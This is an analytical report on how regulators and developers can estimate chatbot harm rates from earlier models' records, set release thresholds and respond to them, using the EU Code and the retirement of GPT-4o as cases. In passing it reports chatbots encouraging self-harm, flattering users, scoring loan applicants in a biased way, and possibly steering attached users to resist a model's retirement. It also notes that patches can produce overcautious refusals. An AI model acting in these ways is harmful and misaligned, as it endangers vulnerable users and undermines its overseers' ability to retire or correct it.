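The power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, lets a statistician use the earlier record at reduced weight. Simply adding the two records together would treat the models as identical, while ignoring the earlier record would discard nearly all the data. The method raises the probability of the earlier record to the power of a weight, a, between 0 and 1. For a Poisson count, this is equivalent to multiplying both the number of harms and the number of conversations by a. With a = 0.1, the 20 harms in 10 million conversations count as 2 harms in 1 million.

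The calculation also needs an assumption about the rate before any data arrive. A common choice is a Gamma distribution with a shape of 0.5 and a rate parameter near zero, which adds the equivalent of half a harm and almost no conversations. Combining this with both records gives another Gamma distribution. Measured in millions of conversations, its mean is

(0.5 + 20a + 0) ÷ (10a + 0.01)

where the second 0 is the number of harms in the new tests and 0.01 million is the number of tests. The results for four weights are:

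| Weight a | The earlier record counts as | Mean, per million conversations | 95% upper bound, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 harms in 10 million | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 2 harms in 1 million | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 harms in 100,000 | 6.4 | 22 |
| 0 | Nothing | 50 | 190 |

If the assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below the upper bound. The mean of 50 in the last row comes almost entirely from the half a harm in the starting assumption, because 10,000 clean tests say little about such a rare event. (The rule of three would give an even higher bound of 300 per million, since it does not assume that low rates are more likely.)

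Suppose a regulator will allow the release only if the upper bound is below 10 per million. The new model passes with a = 0.1 and fails with a = 0.01, although the tests and the history are the same. To pass without the earlier record, the developer would need more than 190,000 tests with no harms. The case for release therefore depends mostly on the value someone chooses for a.

The Poisson assumption may also be wrong. If one popular prompt led to 15 of the 20 harms, the harms were not independent, and the record contains much less information than it seems to. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to inform major decisions about AI, but not to determine them until the estimates become more reliable. That caution is reasonable here because one debatable choice can change the estimate from 5.5 to 22.

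### How to choose the weight

A developer can check a proposed weight against its own past releases. For each release, it calculates an upper bound from the previous model's record and whatever tests were available before release, then compares the bound with the rate it later observed. If the method works, the observed rate should exceed a 95 per cent bound in about one release in 20. If it exceeds the bound in five of 20, the weight is probably too high.

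This check also shows how much rates vary between models, and the weight should reflect that variation. With a = 0.1, the distribution in the example has a standard deviation of about 63 per cent of its mean, which is reasonable if the rates of successive models typically differ by about that much.

But the right weight also depends on the size of the record. Suppose the earlier model had caused 2,000 harms in a billion conversations, which is the same rate. With a = 0.1, the record would count as 200 harms, and the upper bound would fall from 5.5 to about 2.2 per million. This would be a mistake, because more data about the old model do not make the new one more like it. The developer would have to reduce the weight to 0.001 to get back to 5.5. A regulator that set one weight for every company would therefore accept upper bounds that are too low for the companies with the most users.

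There is little published evidence on how well past records predict later harm. In OpenAI's study of deployment simulation, the previous model's rates of misbehaviour predicted GPT-5.4's as well overall as replayed conversations did. This is a good reason to give some weight to a recent record from the same company. However, some rates changed considerably between releases, and the study did not cover injuries or loan decisions.

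Most companies have released too few models for a reliable check and would have to share records to cover more. Their records also leave out models they tested and decided not to release, so the results apply only to new models that have passed similar tests.

Giving an earlier model's results a low weight cannot correct for a known trend. It widens the range of plausible rates, but the range stays centred near the earlier model's rate unless the weight is tiny. In the September 2026 audit by Nepal and colleagues, the newer version of each of the five chatbots stopped recommending outside help sooner than the older version did. An assessor who thought this was dangerous would have to raise the predicted rate as well as reduce the weight.

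Giving moderate weight to evidence from earlier models also does not allow for a sudden large change. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new training method has raised the rate of harm to 40 per million, and otherwise the rate is about 2.5 per million. Even at the higher rate, 10,000 tests have a 67 per cent chance of finding no harm. Finding none therefore reduces the chance of the higher rate only from 10 to about 7 per cent. The expected rate is then 5.2 per million, twice what it would be if the higher rate were not a possibility.

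### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The European Commission's Code reduces some of a company's duties if its new model resembles an earlier one. The company first chooses a "safe reference model" for a particular risk. It must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. In the second case, the EU's AI Office must also have received a report on the model.

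The company also has to know enough about the reference model's design, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models. To use another company's model as the reference, it would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the parameters. Finally, it must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

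A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would lead it to expect a material increase in risk.

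The company must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for what it does not know about the reference model.

If the new model qualifies, the company can release it without having independent evaluators test it for that risk. It also does not have to give them free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for its most capable models. The company must still assess the new model and show the AI Office that the comparison is justified. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

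*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) explains the purpose using Anthropic's three sizes of model. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for those two. This is sensible for weapons, because a model that is worse at chemistry is less useful to someone making a chemical weapon. It also leaves evaluators more time for the most dangerous model.

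The second condition works much less well for assessing harm from ordinary use. Its benchmarks measure general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A less capable chatbot would easily meet this condition, but it might also be worse at recognising that a teenager is hinting at suicide. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, so a company may offer them free to far more people. The third condition covers differences in behaviour, but only if the company knows about them or has grounds to suspect them.

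The Code will probably have little effect on the three harms anyway. It requires companies to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. When they look for other risks, they must draw on a list of examples that includes risks to non-discrimination, public mental health and the environment. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a company could argue that biased hiring is not. The European Commission says the safety chapter applies to only a few providers, and the chapter's drafters assumed between 5 and 15. Most makers of companion apps and hiring tools would not be among them.

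### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The EU's test compares a new model with an earlier one. Another test is how much risk the model adds to a world that already has search engines, other chatbots and biased recruiters. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for judging open-weight models by this marginal risk. Such models can benefit innovation, competition and transparency. If people can already do the same damage without a model, keeping its weights private gives up those benefits and prevents little harm.

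*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. Kapoor and colleagues designed it for deliberate misuse, but it can be adapted to a companion app that might encourage self-harm:

| Step | Question for the companion app |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Which users could the app harm, and how? |
| Analyse the existing risk | How often do other apps and websites already encourage such people to hurt themselves? |
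| Analyse existing defences | How well do relatives, moderators and crisis services protect them? |
| Show the marginal risk | What evidence is there that this app would add to the harm? |
| Assess the difficulty of defending against it | Could those defences cope with the extra harm? |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | What would change the answer? |

Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps and made different assumptions. The method makes people state their assumptions, which is useful even to those who disagree with the conclusions.

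The result depends on the baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. Suppose that a new chatbot would cause 4 harms per million conversations:

| Baseline | Harms per million conversations or searches | Apparent marginal risk |
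|---|---|---|
| Search engines and forums | 1 | +3 |
| The company's previous model | 3 | +1 |
| A competitor's model | 6 | −2 |

All three comparisons are accurate, but a company that can choose its baseline after seeing the results has an incentive to choose the last one.

A new model can also cause more harm in total than its predecessor despite a lower rate of harm. If the old model caused 3 harms per million conversations, it caused 300 harms in 100 million conversations. A successor that caused 2 per million would cause 600 if people used it for 300 million conversations. Whether releasing the successor reduces harm depends on how many of those conversations would otherwise have taken place with the old model.

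### The ratchet

Raman and colleagues accept that marginal risk can be useful but warn that it can lead down a "slippery slope". If each model only has to be about as safe as the last, progressively more dangerous models will seem acceptable. They argue that the total risk could rise exponentially as the number of releases grows.

Suppose that each new model causes 10 per cent more harm than its predecessor, and regulators treat every increase as minor. After ten releases, the rate of harm is 2.6 times the original rate. Each increase may go unnoticed because, at about 2 harms per million conversations, an analyst would need roughly 850 million conversations with each of two models to detect a 10 per cent difference reliably.

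The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because published copies stay in circulation and become part of the next model's baseline. Raman and colleagues therefore say the decision to release an open-weight model should not depend on comparing it with the previous one.

The EU Code has a similar exemption. A company does not have to follow the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than some model with published parameters. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model. But it also means that one developer can reduce the duties of all the others by publishing its model's parameters.

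*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the strictest checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter checks for models well below them, but it acknowledges that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm will follow. For self-harm, light checks on weak models would be a mistake, because the companion apps in the Singapore study were far more dangerous than most leading general-purpose chatbots.

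A fixed limit would stop the permitted rate of harm from rising from one release to the next. The regulator could still use the previous model's record to predict the new model's rate, but would compare that prediction with the fixed limit. Marginal risk would remain useful for estimating how much harm a restriction would prevent.

### Medical devices approved by likeness

For decades, the United States has cleared medical devices based on their similarity to earlier ones. Under a procedure known as 510(k), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear a device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the device must be at least as safe and effective. Manufacturers usually do not need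 a clinical trial.

A predicate can be a device that was on sale before May 1976, when Congress gave the FDA general powers to review devices before sale. A chain of predicates can therefore begin with a device the agency never reviewed. The EU Code has a similar gap. It accepts models from before July 2025 as references without a full assessment, unless the company has reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

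A device cleared through 510(k) can become the predicate for the next one, so small differences can accumulate. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL hip through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA cleared the hip without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 after implant records showed that unusually many patients needed another operation. The Code appears to prevent such long chains, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that used the exemptions has skipped parts of it.

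*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA saw a risk of serious harm or death. Of the recalled devices, 71 per cent had come through 510(k), which clears devices based on their likeness to an earlier product, and 19 per cent through the stricter process that requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. Likeness to an earlier product therefore failed to exclude many serious faults, but the figures do not show that 510(k) devices are more dangerous, because far more devices use that route.

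A 2023 study by Kadakia and colleagues is more informative about predecessors. They found that devices whose predicates had been through the most serious class of recall were 6.4 times as likely to have such a recall as similar devices with other predicates. Some kinds of device may be riskier than others, so the new devices did not necessarily inherit their predicates' faults. The predecessor's record was still clearly a valuable warning sign, yet a manufacturer could use a recalled device to support the case for a new one.

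### Evidence of harm or an excuse for it?

If an earlier chatbot caused 2 harms per million conversations, its developer can predict that the new one will probably cause about as many, and the new model's record can confirm or refute that prediction. The developer can also argue that society should accept this rate from the new chatbot because it tolerated the same rate from the earlier one. That argument is a judgement about what is acceptable, which data on the earlier model cannot settle.

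If the earlier record had shown 20 harms per million instead of 2, a regulator who treats it as evidence should be more reluctant to allow the new model. When the record is used as an excuse, the higher figure makes release easier, because the new model has a lower standard to meet.

Raman and colleagues, responding to the method of Kapoor and colleagues, objected to excusing one unmitigated risk with another. A reasonable reply is that if a new lending model refuses fewer creditworthy minority applicants than the loan officers it replaces, blocking it leaves those applicants worse off. That is a good argument for replacing the officers' decisions, but it does not show that the model's remaining discrimination is acceptable. The argument also fails if the bank could have bought a fairer model.

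### Why a bad record should count for more

A clean record and a bad one are not equally informative when assessors are unsure how similar two models are. This table shows the 95 per cent upper bounds for a new model with 10,000 clean tests, after three possible records for the earlier model:

| Harms in the earlier model's 10 million conversations | Bound per million if a = 0.1 | Bound per million if a = 0.01 |
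|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 17 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 22 |
| 200 | 28 | 50 |

With a limit of 10 per million, doubts about similarity can turn a pass into a failure after a clean record. After 200 harms, the new model fails with either weight, and the mean barely changes, from about 20 per million with the higher weight to 23 with the lower one.

The same asymmetry has other causes. One well-documented failure shows that such failures can happen, whereas no number of safe conversations can rule them out. Records are also more likely to omit real harms than to include false ones, at least where reviewers confirm each case. Wrongly releasing a model can lead to deaths, while wrongly delaying one usually wastes time and money, although a delay can also lead to deaths if the new model would have been safer.

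The EU Code also treats evidence of safety differently from evidence of risk. A company can rely on a competitor's safe model only if it has almost complete information about that model, but a serious incident or near miss with any similar model can require the company to revisit its own assessment, even if it has only public information.

However, an earlier model's bad record should not rule out every successor, because developers fix faults. They can show this more efficiently by replaying the conversations in which the earlier model failed than by running random tests. Suppose the earlier model caused harm in 200 conversations by encouraging self-harm. If the new model does so in only 10 of them when they are replayed, that is good evidence that the developer has fixed most of the known failures, provided that it did not train the new model on those conversations. It is not evidence about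 failures that the old model never had.

Giving more weight to bad records could also penalize companies for investigating honestly. A company that investigates every complaint will confirm more harms than one that ignores them. To avoid rewarding the second company, a regulator should give zero weight to any record made without adequate monitoring, which leaves an upper bound of 190 per million.

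### Missing records and new harms

Even a company that monitors its models carefully will miss some harms. If the 20 confirmed harms were only a fifth of the true number, as in the earlier example of losses in monitoring, the earlier model caused about 100. With a = 0.1, the estimate for the new model then rises from 2.5 to about 12 per million, and the upper bound from 5.5 to 26. Reducing the weight would not correct this error, because it comes from harms missing from the record, not from differences between the models.

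To make such a correction, analysts need an estimate of how many harms the monitoring misses, which they can get by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Records can also be lost before anyone needs them. Companies that follow the Code must keep technical documentation for at least ten years after release, and information about serious incidents for at least five. The Code does not require them to keep every conversation, and keeping them all would create serious privacy problems.

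A clean record can also be irrelevant because the harm was not yet possible. Suppose the earlier chatbot had 10 million safe conversations, but only 5,000 used a voice feature that the new product turns on for everyone. Only those 5,000 are evidence about harms that depend on the voice. By the rule of three, they exclude rates above 600 per million, but not lower ones.

Slow harms cause a similar problem. If emotional dependence usually takes six months to develop and the developer replaces each model after four, no single model's record will show the full effect. Users may keep the same account and artificial companion throughout, so researchers would have to follow them across versions. The researchers could then see the harm but might struggle to tell which version caused it.

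For models that may develop unexpected properties, Barrett and colleagues suggest leaving a margin between the worst plausible failure and the level of unacceptable risk. Past incidents, including those with other companies' products, can help assessors imagine that failure. But assessors cannot use them to estimate the rate of a harm to which nobody has yet been exposed. For such a harm, the developer has to rely on tests, on knowledge of how the harm might arise, and on a release small enough to limit the damage if both the tests and that knowledge are wrong.

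## What to do when a threshold is crossed

A company that waits for bad results before deciding how to respond has a motive to doubt them, because responding means spending money and admitting a fault. It can reduce this temptation by committing in advance to a specific action if the evidence reaches a set level.

### Writing a usable trigger

"We will act if our chatbot encourages self-harm too often" commits a company to nothing. A usable trigger states the measure, the population, the interval, the level, the person responsible and the action. These three triggers are illustrations, with invented numbers:

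| | Discrimination | Encouragement of self-harm | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Ratio of approval rates between racial groups, among people who meet the same repayment criteria | Confirmed cases of active encouragement per million conversations | Nitrogen dioxide downwind of a data centre's turbines, minus the upwind level |
| Population | Everyone whose loan application the model scored | All users, with under-18s also counted separately | Homes within two kilometres |
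| Interval | The past twelve months, recalculated every quarter | All conversations since the last update, checked weekly | Each calendar month |
| Level | Lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval below 0.8 | A sequential test shows a rate above 2 | Average difference above 10 micrograms per cubic metre |
| Person responsible | The bank's chief risk officer | The developer's head of safety | The site manager |
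| Action | Within five days, loan officers stop using the scores | Within 24 hours, the previous version returns | Within 24 hours, the turbines stop and computing moves elsewhere |

The separate count for under-18s prevents a low overall rate from hiding a high rate among teenagers. The bank needs a longer interval than the chatbot because it may receive too few applications in a month to reveal a gap.

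NIST's stopping rule does not specify most of these details, but its framework says that someone must be responsible for deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. Barrett and colleagues include this step in their guidance. The person responsible needs the authority to act immediately, and their pay should preferably not depend on the product's growth.

A compromise between an automatic rule and case-by-case judgement is to take the action unless the responsible person gives the regulator written reasons for cancelling it. A company can also set a lower threshold for starting an investigation, so that it has read the relevant conversations by the time the rate reaches the limit.

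### Weighing two possible mistakes

Someone who has to act on uncertain evidence can continue when the harm is too high or intervene when it is not. The expected-loss rule compares these mistakes. Intervene if

p × C > (1 − p) × N

where p is the probability that the true harm exceeds the limit, C is the loss from continuing if it does, and N is the loss from acting needlessly if it does not. This means acting whenever p is above N ÷ (C + N).

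Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a chatbot's rate of harm is above the limit. If it is, another month of normal use will lead to 12 serious injuries that a restriction would prevent. If it is not, a month's restriction will lead to 3 injuries among people who lose a source of support. The expected loss is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 injuries from continuing and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 from restricting, so the company should restrict the chatbot even though it is probably within the limit. Restricting is better whenever the chance of being above the limit exceeds the break-even probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 12), or 20 per cent. If the restriction would prevent only half of the 12 injuries, the break-even probability rises to 33 per cent and the company should not restrict it.

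Irreversible decisions change the break-even much more. If the developer publishes the model's parameters and people use copies for two years, the loss is 12 injuries a month for 24 months, or 288 injuries. If a month's delay would let the developer find and fix the fault, and the loss from a needless delay is still 3, the break-even falls to about 1 per cent. A bank, however, can reduce the loss from continuing by reopening wrongly refused applications and compensating some of the applicants.

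Waiting can be better than either choice if it produces better data. Suppose a one-week study would show for certain whether the chatbot exceeds the limit, and a month has four weeks:

| Option | Expected injuries |
|---|---|
| Continue for the month | 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 |
| Restrict for the month | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 |
| Continue during the study, then decide | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 |
| Restrict during the study, then decide | 0.7 × 0.75 ≈ 0.5 |

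The last option is best if researchers can do the study with stored conversations. If they need live ones, the company should continue for the week. If the study took three weeks, continuing during it would result in 2.7 expected injuries, and an immediate restriction for the month would be better. A developer that has already published the model's parameters doesn't have this choice, because people can copy the parameters during the study.

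The rule needs a value for p, which may rest on debatable estimates from earlier models. It also needs both losses in the same unit, and a company that estimates the losses itself has an incentive to make N large. A regulator could set the method for estimating the losses before anyone sees the results. Even then, if a small change in p would reverse the rule's result, that result should only inform the decision, as Koessler and colleagues advise.

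### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

A statistical test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong. If an analyst tests each month's data separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 per cent. If the analyst instead adds each month's data to the earlier data, the results overlap and the chance rises more slowly, but it still reaches about 19 per cent after ten equally spaced checks. An analyst who keeps checking for long enough will almost certainly get a false alarm.

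A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent equally between the checks, so each of twelve checks uses a level of about 0.4 per cent. This is stricter than necessary when the data overlap. Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, are designed for continuous checking. They compare how well two possible rates fit all the data so far.

For the self-harm trigger, the analyst could compare the limit of 2 harms per million conversations with a rate of 4. After y harms in n million conversations, the second rate explains the data better by a factor of

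2^y × e^(−2n)

The test signals when this factor reaches 20. If the true rate is at or below the limit, the chance that the factor will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the analyst looks. The table compares this with a test designed for a single check:

| Conversations so far | Harms expected at the limit | Single check signals at | Sequential test signals at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | 6 | 8 |
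| 5 million | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| 10 million | 20 | 29 | 34 |

Reducing false alarms makes the response slower. If the true rate were 4 per million, the sequential test would need a little over 4 million conversations on average to signal. A very popular chatbot has that many in less than a day, but a small companion app could take years. US health officials use a related method to check weekly data on new vaccines.

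No sequential test can correct for a change in what the company counts, such as the arrival of a better classifier.

### From a patch to retirement

A company can respond to a signal in several ways:

| Response | Example | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A new system prompt or filter | Sometimes overcautious replies to harmless questions |
| Warning | A notice that the chatbot may agree too readily | Little, though it may frighten away people whom the chatbot helps |
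| Age or use restriction | No companion features for under-18s; no use in lending | Adults may have to prove their age; some people lose a service they need |
| Staged release | 1 per cent of users get the update first | Most people wait for improvements, and the first group bears more of the risk |
| Rollback | The previous version returns | New features disappear, and old faults come back |
| Retirement | The company withdraws the model | Users lose tools, habits and sometimes a relationship |

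The least disruptive response that works is usually the best, but a warning offers little protection against any of the three harms. A suicidal user may ignore it, a loan applicant cannot use it to correct the score, and a neighbour still breathes the polluted air. Patches are fast but can fail in new ways, so they may work best as stopgaps before a rollback, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

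A restriction can also apply only to certain conversations. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending distressed users' conversations to other models, whichever model the users had chosen. This could protect someone in danger without taking the model away from everyone, but some users objected strongly. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) studied posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and found that 21 per cent of those making a demand opposed such changes to the model's behaviour.

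### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. After an outcry, it restored the model for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that newer versions now offered more warmth and better support for creative work.

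The announcement did not give safety as a reason. But *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, cites people briefed on the decision who said officials had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes and wanted to move users to safer alternatives. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over suicides and delusions. Because the company had not announced what would trigger a model's retirement, outsiders cannot tell whether the harm had crossed a limit or the model had become inconvenient to maintain.

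The public evidence of harm was worrying but hard to interpret. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had been the default model in the most popular chatbot for 451 days, so it would probably appear in many cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

The evidence of benefit has similar weaknesses. Brandon Estrella, a marketer from Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. His account deserves to be taken seriously, but nobody knows whether another model would have done the same.

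The remaining 0.1 per cent of users could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. They paid at least $20 a month and had to select GPT-4o from a menu for each new chat, so they were probably more attached to it than most. Removing the model may therefore have done the most harm to the people at greatest risk from emotional dependence. One user, a former family therapist, feared that the loss could lead to suicides.

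#### What users objected to

Users protested for reasons besides grief. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the model's first removal in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or similar tasks. Many users also resented losing the right to choose. Lai concludes that how a company makes such a change can matter as much as the result.

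Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts runs to March 2026 and covers the final retirement. Among the posts that made a demand, 46 per cent wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 per cent wanted continued access, and 12 per cent wanted a fairer transition. These figures describe 6,270 accounts that chose to protest, not GPT-4o's users in general. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking its accuracy.

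The complaint about short notice is persuasive. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that paying adults would keep access to GPT-4o, at least for the time being. Users then got 15 days' notice of its retirement, which the #keep4o community (2026) called a "calculated breach of trust" in a press release. By contrast, OpenAI promises business customers, who use its models through the API, at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline.

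Users also said that the newer models had less empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this with 2,100 replies to 14 emotionally difficult scenarios and found no significant difference in empathy between GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The users could still be right, because most people had moved to GPT-5.2, which the study did not test, and short scenarios cannot reproduce months of shared history.

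Deciding how much weight to give users' protests against a model's retirement is harder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. If so, the most harmful product might have the most passionate defenders. But people who really benefited would protest too, so a company cannot dismiss the protests as a symptom of harmful attachment.

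#### A better way to retire a model

OpenAI could have given six months' notice, stopped new users from selecting GPT-4o, and offered extra support to those who used it most. It could also have removed the model for randomly chosen users first and compared how often they and the users who still had it showed signs of suicidal intent, to learn whether removing it protected people or hurt them. If the danger was too urgent for six months' notice, the company should have said so.

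In May 2026, the #Keep4o Community (2026) proposed another option, a paid "legacy tier" with a daily limit on use. The limit might reduce dependence, but it could cut people off during a crisis, and the model would still have the same faults.

After retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI left it in the API, where other companies could still build products on it. OpenAI plans to shut down the last general versions on 14 January 2027. It announced that date only three months in advance, and its notice gives no reason for the shorter period. Companies almost never delete a retired model completely, according to *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026). A company can therefore usually reverse a retirement, as OpenAI did in August 2025, even if users experience it as final.

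### Why open-weight models need stricter decisions before release

Some supporters of GPT-4o now want a copy that nobody can take away. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that a campaigner called BlueBeba asked OpenAI in October to publish the model's parameters as an archive, without the training data or methods. People could then keep using the model privately and researchers could study it, and OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run it.

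If OpenAI had released the model's weights, it would lose almost every response in the table above. It could publish a patched version, but nobody would have to install it. It could ask websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop hosting them, which would reduce use but not reach private copies. A legal order to recall the model would not delete those copies either. Anyone with a copy could also train away its safeguards.

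This is why the break-even probability in the earlier example fell from 20 to about 1 per cent. A developer can get stronger evidence by running the model on its own servers for several months, monitoring it, and publishing the parameters only if the record is good enough. Researchers and small companies would have to wait longer for the model, but they would still get it.

GPT-4o already has a long record, so OpenAI would know more about it than about a new model, but its record on self-harm is a reason for caution. Publishing GPT-4o would add less risk if equally risky open models were already available.

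### Who can order a withdrawal?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents about general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, require providers to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw models from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

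Using the power will be difficult. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models is small. Enforcement for systems such as hiring and credit tools will depend largely on national authorities. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) notes that by March only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

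Regulators have already used older laws to restrict AI products. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The authority did not have to show that Replika had caused anyone to harm themselves.

No US federal agency has a general power to recall a model because of its effects on society. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2023, it reached a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and had done so more often in Black and Asian communities. State attorneys general can ask courts to order changes to a product. Courts can also stop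 a company from running turbines that violate the Clean Air Act.

Authorities have restricted particular AI products over discrimination and self-harm. But no authority in the EU or the US is publicly known to have ordered the withdrawal of a general-purpose model because of discrimination, self-harm or environmental damage.

### Should regulators wait for better evidence?

Raman and colleagues want thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and would err on the side of safety when data are limited. They argue in Tech Policy Press that a company's response plan has to include refusing to release a model. Their position is especially convincing for slow harms, because good evidence may arrive only after many people have suffered. Companies also control much of the data, so if regulators could act only on proof, a company would benefit from not looking for harm, and its users would suffer as a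 result.

Critics of precaution reply that restrictions can harm people too. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because both acting and failing to act create risks. The victims of a restriction are also harder to identify. A bereaved family can sue a chatbot company, but nobody can tell who would have lived if a regulator had not restricted the chatbot.

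A 2004 warning about antidepressants shows how this could happen. After trials linked the drugs to more suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people, the US Food and Drug Administration required a prominent warning. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu et al., 2014) estimated that adolescents' use of the drugs then fell by about 31 per cent, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22 per cent. It found no change in completed suicides, and other researchers disputed whether poisonings were a good measure of suicide attempts. The study shows that even a mild response to real evidence of risk can do serious harm, though it does not prove that the warning did more harm than good.

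Precaution makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to reverse and a delay would do little harm, as with publishing a model's parameters or building a power station beside homes. Its critics have a better case when a company can change the product in a day and vulnerable people already depend on it. In those cases, a regulator could impose a restriction that expires after, say, three months unless new evidence justifies renewing it, and require the company to provide the data needed to decide.
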